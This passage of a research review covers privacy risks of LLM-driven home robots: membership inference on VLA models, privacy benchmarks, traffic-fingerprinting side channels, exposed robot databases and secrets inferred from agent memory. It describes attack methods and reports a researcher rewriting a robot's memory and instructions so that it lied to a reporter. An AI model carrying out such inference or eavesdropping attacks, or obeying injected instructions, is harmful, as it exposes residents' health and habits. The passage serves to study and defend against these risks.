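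Christie and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to guess the key. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, which allow about 4.3 billion combinations. Someone with a copy of the policy and its key network could make unlimited guesses, and would need far fewer if people chose weak passwords. PRoP also does not hide a preference from someone who watches the robot serve its user.

Personal data can also be stored outside the policy's weights. Gong and colleagues describe TidyBot, a household robot whose language model turns a few examples of where someone keeps things into general rules. One such rule could be "medicine goes in the top drawer", which anyone could read. They also describe a surgical VLA model that stores a list of numbers for each surgeon, from which researchers could identify individuals by their style and skill. A robot that adapts how it hands objects to a resident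 might store signs of a tremor in the same way.

### Testing whether a recording trained a model

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular recording was part of a model's training data. The answer can itself be private. If a manufacturer trained a robot only on recordings of patients at a Parkinson's clinic, confirming that someone's recording was in the data would reveal that person's diagnosis.

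In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on VLA models they had trained further on simulated manipulation tasks. They trained on half of the demonstrations, held back the rest and measured how well an attacker could tell the two halves apart. The table shows AUROC scores (0.5 is chance), averaged over four sets of tasks. All of these attacks need the recorded images and the original instruction.

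| Signal | What else the attacker needs | OpenVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One moment of a recording** | | | |
| Probability the model gives the recorded action | Recorded action, model's probabilities | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Model's confidence in its own action | Model's probabilities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Distance between the model's action and the recorded one | Recorded action | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| **A whole recording** | | | |
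| Average distance between the actions | Recorded actions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Smoothness of the model's actions | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| How sharply the model's actions change direction or speed | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The smoothness attack feeds the recorded images to the model one at a time and measures how much its output changes from one step to the next. If the model's action at step $t$ is $\hat{a}_t$, the score for a recording with $T$ steps is

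$$s = -\frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \hat{a}_t - \hat{a}_{t-1} \rVert_2.$$

A higher score means smoother motion, which suggests that the model is reproducing a demonstration from its training. The score worked almost perfectly on OpenVLA but poorly on π0-fast, so smoothness alone is not a reliable signal for every VLA model. Comparing the model's actions with the recorded ones worked well on both.

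The attacker in this study already has the recording and learns only that the model trained on it. Someone who can only watch the robot cannot carry out the attack, because it requires feeding chosen images to the model. The attack may also work less well on models that train briefly on very large collections, since Peng and colleagues studied only further training on about 200 demonstrations at a time.

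The leak appeared early in that training. On one set of tasks, the score for comparing single actions rose from 0.50 before training to 0.80 after 1,000 steps, when the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks. The score was above 0.9 by the time the success rate reached about 70%. Stopping training early would therefore protect privacy only by leaving the robot less capable.

Other defences involved a similar trade-off. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but badly damaged performance, since a robot needs precise movements to grasp things. The best compromise was randomly switching off parts of the network while it runs, which lowered the score to 0.72 and kept the success rate at 67%.

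A resident who had kept a copy of the robot's recordings could also use the same attack to check whether the manufacturer had trained a model on them without permission.

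## What the robot's behaviour reveals to people and eavesdroppers

A robot can also reveal private facts by doing its job. In the tablets example, it might hand over the packet in front of a dinner guest, read the label aloud, or tell a grandchild who asks that it is fetching medicine. An observer with no access to the robot's data may also learn private facts from outside the house, because the robot's network traffic changes with its actions.

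### Speaking and acting in front of the wrong person

Removing private details from exports does not stop the dinner guest from learning about the tablets when the robot hands them over. The robot has to notice the guest, infer that the resident would rather keep the medicine private, and find another way to do the errand, such as waiting or bringing the packet in a bag. In many designs, the same model that plans the task also makes that judgement.

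Robots that people talk to may also have more private information to leak. *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of how people in the United States view social robots in the home, warns that conversations with these robots often lead users to share more than they should. For robots that would interact with children, participants wanted complete control over the data and preferred that the robot ask permission each time it used a child's data. A robot could ask before repeating something a child had told it, but asking each time it drove down a hall with a child in it would be impractical.

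*Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that software agents become more likely to treat private facts as shareable after they see other agents disclose them. A robot in a family that talks openly about a grandmother's illness might become equally open with visitors, though the study did not test this.

### Tests with written scenes

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tests whether models can make such judgements. Its benchmark, EAPrivacy, has more than 400 scenarios in which a language model acts as a robot's planner. The model receives only text, which describes the scene in PDDL, a formal language that lists objects, their positions and the available actions. Most of the tests also include short cues about what people are doing and saying. Shen and colleagues tested ten models, six of them at two levels of reasoning, and count these as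 16.

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive objects | Find one private object, such as a passport, among harmless ones | Average success fell from 64% with 3 harmless objects to 52% with 30 |
| Changing settings | Pick the best of three actions, for example when a meeting starts in a room the robot is meant to clean | The best model was right 59% of the time |
| Task against privacy | Carry out an order that covers an object someone wants to keep private | 71–98% of plans violated privacy |
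| Privacy against safety | Decide between two actions in situations such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat | Models were right 89–100% of the time |

The first result probably makes the models look worse than they are. Most flagged items such as knives and glass cups, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a narrow understanding of sensitivity. But in their sample prompt, they ask only which items are "sensitive" and do not mention privacy, so a knife is a reasonable answer. When the researchers gave six versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 a plain list of 30 items instead of a formal scene description, the average success rate rose from 57% to 91%. The models could usually identify a social security card as private but often failed to pick it out of the scene description.

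In the test with changing settings, random guessing would score 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59%, GPT-5 scored 41% with high reasoning effort, and GPT-4o never chose the best action. When models missed the best action, they tended to choose the neutral one rather than the worst. The published accuracies imply that this test had only 22 questions, of which the best model answered 13 correctly, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

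Five PhD-level raters at one US university set the correct answers, judging by American norms. They mostly agreed with each other. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, a rater typically differed from the group's average by 0.61 points, while the closest model differed by about 1.3. But five people from one university are a small sample for deciding how a robot should behave in private spaces such as bedrooms.

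The test of conflicts between a task and privacy is the closest to the tablets errand. In one scenario, the model learns that someone is hiding a present on a desk and is then told to clear the desk. The paper's summary reports that models put the task first in up to 86% of cases, but in its full results two models reach 98%. Ignoring privacy did not help the models finish the job, since none averaged more than 21% on task completion. The test counts any handling of the private object as a violation, so a robot that moved the present without showing it to anyone would still fail.

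The same models did much better when they chose from three ready-made actions. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 picked an acceptable action every time, although 78% of the plans it wrote itself violated privacy. This suggests that it can recognise privacy problems that it often fails to avoid when planning, and that a robot should therefore check each proposed step for privacy before acting rather than rely on the planner alone.

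Models can also reveal a secret while performing a helpful task. In the safety tests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B publicly exposed the contents of a lost letter while returning it to its owner.

### Tests with pictures and sound

A robot has to recognise a meeting from what its cameras and microphones pick up. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* therefore replaces most of the written descriptions with images, video and audio from a simulator built on the Unity game engine. The paper shares two authors with the earlier study, and its benchmark, ImmersedPrivacy, also has more than 400 scenarios. The researchers tested eight models, four of them both with and without explicit reasoning, and counted each mode separately.

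In the first test, the models again had to find a private object among harmless ones. When they saw the scene only from a distance, their success fell as the clutter increased, while five human evaluators found nearly every private object in the same pictures. When the models could ask for closer views, most found about 80% of the private objects, however cluttered the scene. GPT-4o-mini went from finding almost none to being one of the best. Much of the failure at a distance was therefore due to the models not seeing the objects clearly, though several still flagged more harmless objects as the clutter increased.

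The researchers tested more directly whether four of the models failed to see private objects or failed to recognise them as sensitive. They showed each model close-up pictures, asked it to list every object it could see, and then asked which of those objects were sensitive. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Pro left the private object off its list in 30–34% of cases, a problem that a better camera might reduce. Qwen3-Omni-Flash listed the object more often, but in 28–38% of cases it listed the object and then failed to call it sensitive, which a better camera would do little to fix.

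Close-up views also reduce privacy. Huang, Pan and colleagues proposed that a robot lower its camera resolution as it approaches an object, but the robot might then lose the detail it needs to recognise the object as private.

The second test measured how often models chose the most fitting action as social settings changed. Qwen3.5 with reasoning scored highest, at 65%, and GPT-5.4 scored 64%. In a home-care scene, nine of ten models chose to speak to the resident even when the resident was on the phone. Several models were too cautious in another scene and knocked on the door of an empty office. The correct answers came from the same five raters as in EAPrivacy, who had judged written versions of the scenes, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

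In one scenario of the last test, a character does not want the children to see some pill bottles. Someone else, who has not heard this, then tells the robot to take everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model has to select every acceptable action from three options, two of which are harmless and one of which involves the private object. There are seven ways to select at least one action, and only one is right, so random guessing succeeds about 14% of the time.

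Gemini 3.1 Pro made exactly the right selection in 51% of cases, and no other model exceeded 30%. Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite selected all three actions more than half the time, which would have meant carrying the pill bottles to the cabinet along with everything else. Replacing the recorded dialogue with a transcript barely changed the Gemini models' scores, which suggests they understood the request for privacy but did not act on it. This test did not include the two GPT models.

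### Whether reasoning helps

Shen and colleagues report that explicit reasoning often made models worse at protecting privacy, but the ImmersedPrivacy results mostly improved with it. The detailed figures conflict less than these conclusions do.

| Measure | Model | Reasoning off or low | Reasoning on or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EAPrivacy** | | | |
| Best action chosen (higher is better) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 59% |
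| | GPT-5 | 27% | 41% |
| | Qwen3 30B | 18% | 27% |
| Own plan violated privacy (lower is better) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 74% |
| | GPT-5 | 77% | 78% |
| | Qwen3 30B | 78% | 98% |
| **ImmersedPrivacy** | | | |
| Best action chosen (higher is better) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 45% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 56% | 65% |
| Exactly the right selection (higher is better) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 51% |
| | Qwen3.5 | 30% | 18% |

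In both studies, reasoning usually helped models choose the most suitable action for a social setting. It did harm mainly in Qwen models when an order conflicted with someone's wish for privacy. Both teams suspect that reasoning can make a model focus on the explicit order and neglect a wish it has to infer. Shen and colleagues also found that reasoning made Gemini 2.5 flag more harmless objects relative to private ones, but this was in the test with the ambiguous prompt.

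All these models are older than the strongest ones available today, so a robot with a current model would probably score higher. Better vision should remove many of the errors in cluttered scenes, but it would help less with a model that understood the request about the pill bottles and obeyed the later order anyway. Both studies also took place entirely in simulation, where a model selects an action or writes a plan and no robot moves.

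### How encrypted traffic identifies actions

Someone outside the house can learn about a robot's behaviour even if the robot never says or shows anything private. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how an eavesdropper on the link between a robot and its cloud model could capture scene descriptions, coordinates and session history. Encryption hides this content but not the size, timing or direction of the messages.

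Message size survives encryption because the common methods do not make all messages the same length. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain,

$$\text{size of encrypted message} = \text{size of original message} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. A longer command therefore produces a longer encrypted message. If opening a robot's gripper always takes a short message and moving its arm always triggers a longer reply, an observer can tell the two apart without decrypting either.

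An observer who owns the same model of robot can record its traffic during known actions and look for the same patterns in someone else's. One way to do this is to slide a known pattern $x$ along the observed traffic $y$ and calculate how well they match at each position $m$:

$$r[m] = \sum_n x[n]\, y[n+m].$$

Suppose the pattern is 1, 3, 1 and the traffic is 0, 1, 3, 1, 0. The scores at the three positions are 6, 11 and 6, so the pattern occurs at the second position, where the score is highest. A classifier can then learn which sequences of commands and pauses make up an action such as pouring water.

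### Experiments with robot arms

Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022), in *Can You Still See Me?*, recorded encrypted traffic between a small uArm robot and the computer that controlled it. A neural network classified seven movements, along one, two or three axes, using features such as message length and response time. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 14% for random guessing. The method recognised whole tasks more accurately, identifying pushing and pulling 97% of the time, packing 88%, and picking up and placing an object 84%.

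When Shah and colleagues added delays of 100 milliseconds to their simulated network, the classifier became perfect. This is surprising because irregular delays normally blur the timing of messages. They suggest that the delays increased the timing differences between movements. The classifier may instead have learned marks that the simulated network left on the recordings of each movement. The result needs confirmation on a real network.

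*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (Tang, Barradas and colleagues, 2023) studied a Kinova Gen3, a robot arm designed to work close to people. Scripts made the arm pick up and place an object, pour water, turn on a switch or press a key. The researchers recorded each action 50 times, varying the speed, route and order of commands.

Existing methods for identifying websites from encrypted traffic were only 26.5% to 71.5% accurate on these recordings. Tang and colleagues' method, which matches command patterns, reached 97%. It occasionally confused pouring with picking up and placing, since both involve gripping an object, and pressing a key with turning on a switch, since both involve a tap.

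The 97% comes from an easy version of the problem, in which the observer knew that the robot could perform only these four actions and the arm had a stable cable connection. A household robot communicates over Wi-Fi and performs hundreds of actions, many of which the observer has never recorded. Tang and colleagues also appear to have chosen the match threshold using the same 200 recordings on which they report the accuracy, which may have raised the accuracy slightly. Still, a robot in a care setting may repeat a small set of tasks. If one sequence of movements occurs only in a particular therapy, an observer who recognises it learns which treatment the patient is receiving.

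In both experiments, commands travel over a network to the arm. A robot that computes its own movements sends no such commands, so an eavesdropper would have to rely on other traffic, such as the robot's requests to a cloud planner.

### A vacuum cleaner in two homes

*Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee, 2024) tested whether traffic patterns learned in one home also work in another. The researchers put a Roomba i7 in a home in Oslo, triggered each of six events ten times and looked for sets of message sizes that appeared every time. They then repeated the events with the same robot in a Drammen home of a different size and layout.

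| Event | What it might reveal | Recognised in the second home | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning | When residents expect to be out | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Use of the phone app | A resident is using the app | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Removal of the dust bin | Somebody is at home | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning triggered by another device, for example when a phone leaves the house | Everyone may have left | 6 of 10 | 10 |
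| Cleaning started from the app | The resident may be out | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Cleaning started with the button on the robot | Somebody is at home | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The failures show that exact patterns are fragile. When someone started a cleaning from the app, one reply always had the same length in Oslo but had different lengths in Drammen, so the pattern never matched. The original pattern for app use recognised none of the ten events, so the result depended on a looser one. A classifier that tolerated small differences would probably have done better on all six.

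A burglar would most like to detect cleaning that starts when the residents leave, but the method produced more false alarms than correct detections for this kind of cleaning. Scheduled cleaning was easy to recognise, but it is weaker evidence of an empty house because some people stay in while the robot cleans. A few weeks of traffic could strengthen that evidence. If scheduled cleaning runs every weekday at ten and nobody ever removes the bin before six, the residents are probably out during the day.

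These are small experiments, and little research on robots has followed them. The 2026 review by Gong and colleagues cites only three earlier studies of robot traffic, one on vacuum cleaners and two on industrial or collaborative robots. More recent work has focused on the cloud language models that a robot might consult.

### Traffic from cloud language models

Many cloud models stream their answers, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Even though the stream is encrypted, an eavesdropper can then see the lengths of the tokens and the pauses between them. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this information reveals the topic of a question. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded only the encrypted replies.

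They then estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier found 5–20% of those conversations without flagging any others.

That precision is less certain than it sounds. If the classifier finds a share $r$ of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000 f}.$$

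The study used 11,716 unrelated questions, so it could not have measured a false-alarm rate below about one in 11,716. At that rate, a classifier that found 20% of the target conversations would have a precision of only about 19%. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their figures are extrapolations. The experiment shows clearly that streamed replies reveal something about their topic, but not that an internet provider could pick out one household in ten thousand without mistakes.

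The study covered only one topic and models that are now old, and it did not test robots. A planner that streams its plan to a robot would expose the same kind of information, and it might do so many times during one errand, which would give an eavesdropper more data. But plans for fetching tablets and fetching glasses probably have almost the same length and wording, so an eavesdropper would find them much harder to tell apart than a question about money laundering and one about gardening.

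Software agents are more like robots than chatbots are, because they also work through a task in several steps. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that these agents' encrypted traffic has recognisable patterns, and argues that an observer could use them to identify the agent and then infer sensitive facts about its user. By the same reasoning, if a robot contacts one service for speech, another for planning and a third to order more tablets, the sequence of connections alone might reveal what kind of errand it is running.

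### Sound and processing time

An observer within earshot can learn about a robot's activity from its sounds, without access to the network. *WaveVerif* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers identified robot movements from audio recordings. It investigates a benign use of the same effect, which is to check that a robot has carried out its commands. A neighbour behind a thin wall might learn to recognise the sound of the robot's nightly trip to the bathroom cabinet. How well this works in a home would depend on distance and background noise.

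Sound can also leak through sensors that were not designed to record it. Ulsmåg and colleagues describe research in which attackers used readings from a vacuum cleaner's laser sensor to measure the vibrations of nearby objects, and from these identified songs, television programmes and spoken words. The attackers needed access to the robot's data, so they were not outside observers, but the case shows that a robot without a microphone may still pick up speech.

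Running the model on the robot removes the traffic to a cloud planner, but the model's processing time can still reveal information about the images. *Shape and Substance* (2026) found that some locally run vision-language models take longer on some images than others because the software adapts its work to the image's resolution. Another program on the same computer can measure this time without special permissions. The tests used powerful desktop processors. On a robot, the risk would come mainly from third-party apps that share its computer with the vision model.

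### What it costs to hide the traffic

The simplest defence against traffic analysis is padding, which adds meaningless data so that messages of different lengths look alike. Tang and colleagues tried it on the Kinova arm by rounding the size of every packet (a single unit of network data) up to a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, but it worked badly. With multiples of 700 bytes, their classifier was still right more than 80% of the time. At 800 bytes, its accuracy was about 70%, although padding had already added roughly 700% to the traffic. Accuracy fell to about 40% only at 1,000 bytes. Padding does not change when the packets travel, and the timing alone reveals a good deal about the action.

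A stronger defence sends packets of one size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummies. This is difficult with a robot arm, which cannot start an action until the whole command has arrived. A message of size $s$, split into packets of size $p$ that leave every $t$ seconds, takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{s}{p} \right\rceil t$$

seconds to send, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of packets. The Kinova's control loop runs 1,000 times a second, so Tang and colleagues allowed a delay of one millisecond. If a packet leaves every tenth of a millisecond, a message can take up at most ten packets, and a 900-byte message needs packets of at least 90 bytes. Their system sends messages that would take too long in larger packets, which keeps the arm responsive but reveals that those messages were long.

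At that rate, the connection carried 10,000 packets a second, while the busiest type of command needed about 80. The classifier's accuracy fell to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the total length of each action, which their system does not hide. But one setting that gave this much protection used 478 times the normal bandwidth, which they consider impractical.

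Protecting a cloud model's replies is easier because a planner's answer can usually wait a fraction of a second. McDonald and Bar Or tested three measures on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows a score that combines precision with the share of target conversations found, where 100% means a perfect classifier.

| Measure | Attacker's score without it | Attacker's score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly longer messages |
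| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Short delays |
| Dummy packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

GPT-4o-mini was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after learning of the attack, and the two researchers believe this probably removes the practical danger from current methods. A score of 92.9% is weak support for that belief, especially since the attack improved whenever it had more training data.

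A robot can wait for its complete plan instead of receiving it word by word. An eavesdropper then sees one message and learns little more than its length, which padding can disguise. The robot can keep moving while it waits if it controls its own motors. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) presents a design of this kind. A large model in the cloud does the high-level planning, while a small model on the robot combines the latest available guidance with live camera images and never stops to wait for the cloud. The design is meant to cope with slow networks, but its tolerance for delay would also allow messages to be padded and delayed to hide information from eavesdroppers, and the fast motor commands would never cross the network.

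Such a robot would still reveal when it contacts the planner. To hide the twice-daily request for tablets, it would have to send requests at regular intervals around the clock, most of them dummies, and hold each real request until the next scheduled time. With one request every ten minutes, the resident would wait five minutes on average before the robot started to plan, and the household would pay for 144 requests a day.

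## What stored logs, maps and memory reveal over time

Someone who can read a robot's stored records may do so months after they were made and only then decide what to look for, whereas an eavesdropper has to listen while the robot works.

### Why robots keep records

A robot that drops the packet of tablets in the hall needs a record of what it was doing so that it can pick the packet up and carry on. An engineer needs the sensor readings from that moment to find out why the robot dropped it. The resident would like the robot to remember which drawer the tablets are in, the manufacturer wants recordings to train its next model, and an investigator may want everything it recorded if the robot hurts someone.

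How long a robot's data is needed depends on its purpose. Recovering from an error takes a few minutes of data, while fixing a bug may take a few weeks' worth. A remembered preference is useful for as long as the household keeps the robot, and training data has no natural expiry date. A company that stores one recording for several purposes will probably keep it for the longest of these periods.

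| Record | Main reasons to keep it | What it holds | What months of it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | Error recovery, debugging, accident investigation | Plans, movements, sensor readings and failures, with times | How steady the resident's hands are |
| Saved map | Finding the way on the next errand | Layout, positions of objects, areas to avoid | The arrival of a hospital bed or a cot |
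| Agent memory | Personalisation | Preferences, past requests, notes about people | Illness, debts, quarrels |
| Images and audio | Training, debugging | Rooms, faces, voices | Who visits, and when |
| Access log | Finding out who read the other records | Accounts and times | Mostly the habits of the company's staff |

### What a month of errands adds

An insider can often read data from more stages than a cloud planner can, and can also compare errands over many weeks. One fumbled handover is weak evidence of a tremor, but repeated fumbles are stronger evidence.

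Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident with a tremor needs more than one handover attempt on 30% of errands, and a resident without one on 10%. If $k$ out of $n$ errands took more than one attempt, the insider should multiply the odds of a tremor by

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The robot fetches tablets twice a day, and the insider initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the resident has a tremor. After a week in which 4 of 14 errands took more than one attempt, that estimate rises to about 6%. After 30 days in which 18 of 60 errands did, it is about 99%.

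The calculation treats the errands as independent, which makes the insider's conclusion look more certain than it is. A worn gripper would also cause fumbled handovers week after week. An insider can check for that by looking up the same robot's handovers with other people in the house, which a neighbour at the window can't do.

### Records left open on company servers

In October 2026, The Verge reported that a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, could read 13 million conversations from Eiliko, a small talking robot made by Energize Lab. According to TechSpot's summary of the investigation, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the data appeared to cover every active robot, or about 190 conversations per robot. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

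The company's software had analysed the conversations and recorded what it inferred about each user's relationships and personality. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". The company stored email and IP addresses alongside the profiles. When Azdoufal searched the conversations for "suicide", the database returned passages in which users had asked about death. Someone with this access could find the most vulnerable users without reading all 13 million conversations.

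A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko in August, talked to it for ten minutes and asked whether it shared what it heard. The robot replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He could also alter the robot's memory and instructions, and he made it tell the reporter, falsely, that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident.

Energize Lab had promised in its documents to encrypt voice recordings and delete them immediately after use, but Bliźniuk (2026) reports in *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność* that the data was stored on the servers as plain text. Azdoufal and the journalists wrote to more than ten company email addresses and to employees on LinkedIn, but nobody answered. The records were accessible in August, but without a statement from the company, outsiders can't tell how long the records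 had been open.

The drone maker DJI did respond when Azdoufal found a similar problem with its Romo robot vacuum in early 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that Azdoufal could reach nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. The servers reportedly also exposed the homes' IP addresses, which DroneDJ (2026) notes could reveal the homes' approximate locations. The access did not depend on a language model, but a home robot that uses one would produce the same kinds of data.

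DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the fault itself in late January, that updates fully resolved it, and that DJI saw no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data. But according to DroneXL (2026), Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting in live shortly after a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the problem. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* dates the updates to 8 and 10 February, and Keller reports on the Galaxus website that the gap had definitely closed by 11 February. The exposure therefore lasted at least a week or two after DJI found it, and DJI has not stated when it began. The Romo already held three security certifications when DJI published its statement.

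Toy makers have had similar failures. 700WLW's *AI Toy Maker Reportedly Exposed Thousands Of Responses To Children* (2026) describes a letter from two US senators, whose staff found thousands of audio replies by the Miko toy robot in a public database. The database held only the toy's side of the conversations, but the replies often included children's names and what they had talked about, so deleting the children's voices would not have been enough to protect their privacy. Bondu, which makes talking stuffed animals, left more than 50,000 chat logs open through a web console. The company closed the console quickly and found no misuse beyond the researchers' own visits, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*.

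### People who had permission to look

Development versions of iRobot's J7 vacuum took the Roomba pictures that Choi and colleagues mention, including one of a woman on the toilet, in 2020. The pictures did not come from an insecure server. iRobot sent them to Scale AI, a company that pays workers to label images for training, and workers in Venezuela then reportedly shared some of them in private groups on Facebook and Discord (PetaPixel, *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet*, 2022). Scale AI had received over two million images from iRobot, according to HotHardware. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots and broke the story in December 2022, about two years after the robots took the pictures.

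iRobot confirmed that the pictures were genuine but said that only test units had taken them. Scale AI said that the workers had broken their agreements. Proteus Cyber's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online* adds that more than 95% of iRobot's image data came from the homes of employees or of volunteers who had agreed to host the devices. That agreement is a weaker defence than it appears, since one of the pictures showed a young child.

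The workers had to see the images to label them, so better server security would not have prevented this leak. iRobot could have sent fewer images or removed the people from them first.

Remote operation lets a stranger see inside the home as part of the service. 1X sells a humanoid home robot called NEO, which could do little on its own when the company started taking orders. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes sessions, scheduled by owners, in which a 1X employee in California operates the robot and sees and hears what it picks up. Ynetnews' *NEO* quotes Børnich, the chief executive, as telling reporters, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

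Press accounts don't make clear how much an owner can refuse. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask everyone who pre-ordered its Neo robot to agree to let operators look into their homes. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* mentions that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, and BGR mentions that they can decline some data collection.

The company also promised an app that lets owners blur people's faces, mark rooms as off limits and choose when operators may take control. Blurring faces would not hide a prescription on the bedside table. Marking the bedroom as off limits would hide the prescription, but then an operator couldn't help fetch the tablets. Although 1X can delete a recording, the employee may still remember what was in the room.

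### Secrets that form in an agent's memory

An agent with long-term memory can also reveal a fact that nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with a benchmark called MemJoin. Each of its 288 invented cases spreads the clues to a sensitive fact over four or five conversations, so the agent can infer the fact only by combining conversations.

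In one case, the user's first conversation identifies "Wickerway Circuit" as a repayment schedule for rent arrears at a neighbourhood centre. Two more conversations connect the user's next payment to that name, and the last supplies a date. Later, the user asks the agent to write to a letting desk about changing a payment date. The message does not need to mention arrears. It counts as a full disclosure if it names the schedule, the centre and the date and ties them to the user.

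Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems. Each system decides what to store from each conversation and which records to retrieve for a new task, up to a limit of five. The same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every answer and was told not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. They ran each case three times and counted a fact as disclosed if at least two answers revealed all of it. The figures therefore leave out some damaging partial leaks, such as an answer that tied the user to the repayment schedule but omitted the centre or the date.

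| What the model received | Cases disclosed | Service, place and date all in the store | All three reached the model | Answers that disclosed when all three had reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 13.9% | 100% | 100% | 14.4% |
| MemGPT | 11.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Mem0 | 9.4% | 99.7% | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| SimpleMem | 9.4% | 100% | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| MemoryBank | 8.7% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 10.8% |
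| LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| The full conversations | 22.9% | n/a | 100% | 22.9% |

The model disclosed the secret least often with LangMem, mostly because LangMem had failed to store the clues in recognisable form. When the clues did reach the model, it disclosed the secret about as often as with A-Mem. Mem0 stored almost everything but often failed to retrieve it. With A-Mem and MemGPT, every clue reached the model, but it still disclosed the secret less often than with the full conversations, so it must often have failed to connect the clues or connected them without stating the result.

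A developer who saw only the first column might think LangMem protects privacy when it doesn't. The other systems also look safer than they probably would with better retrieval. When Yang and colleagues gave the model the entire store, disclosure rose with all six systems, and with SimpleMem it nearly doubled to 17.7%. Memory can also lead the model to disclose secrets that it doesn't disclose when it reads the full conversations, which happened with 15 secrets under A-Mem.

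These results apply to people who read the agent's answers. An insider who copies the store is better placed to connect the three values, because five of the six stores held all three in at least 99.7% of trials and the insider has no time limit.

To test how much the connections between records matter, Yang and colleagues replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records with a different label each time. In the 207 cases they compared, where the service, place and date all stayed visible, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. A filter that checks records for sensitive values would not have distinguished the two versions.

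They then compared this measure with four others on all the cases they could pair. The privacy instruction in the table is a stricter version of the one the model already had.

| Measure | Cases disclosed, A-Mem | Cases disclosed, MemGPT | Tasks completed, A-Mem | Tasks completed, MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 11.1% | 20% | 18% |
| Stricter privacy instruction | 13.2% | 5.9% | 20% | 21% |
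| Personal values masked | 0% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Shared names and identifiers replaced | 5.6% | 1.4% | 19% | 21% |
| Only one record retrieved | 0% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Second model filters the answer | 0% | 0.3% | 28% | 28% |

The answer filter increased task completion mainly on tasks that required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. It brought no similar gain on tasks judged by their content. The filter also had information about what each task permitted, which a home robot would have to work out for itself. It leaves the stored memory unchanged, so it offers no protection from an insider. Replacing shared names hardly changed the completion rate, but the model refused more often and gave less helpful answers on tasks judged by their content.

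The low completion rates show that the model was weak at these tasks even without protection. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with other models of 3 to 31 billion parameters and found some disclosure with every memory system in every setting, from 0.7% to 20.1% of cases. They did not test the much larger models that a cloud planner might use, and they used AI judges instead of people to grade the answers.

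No robot took part either. A robot's memory would include things its user never typed, such as an appointment card seen on the fridge, so it would probably contain more clues that could be combined.

### Storing placeholders instead of facts

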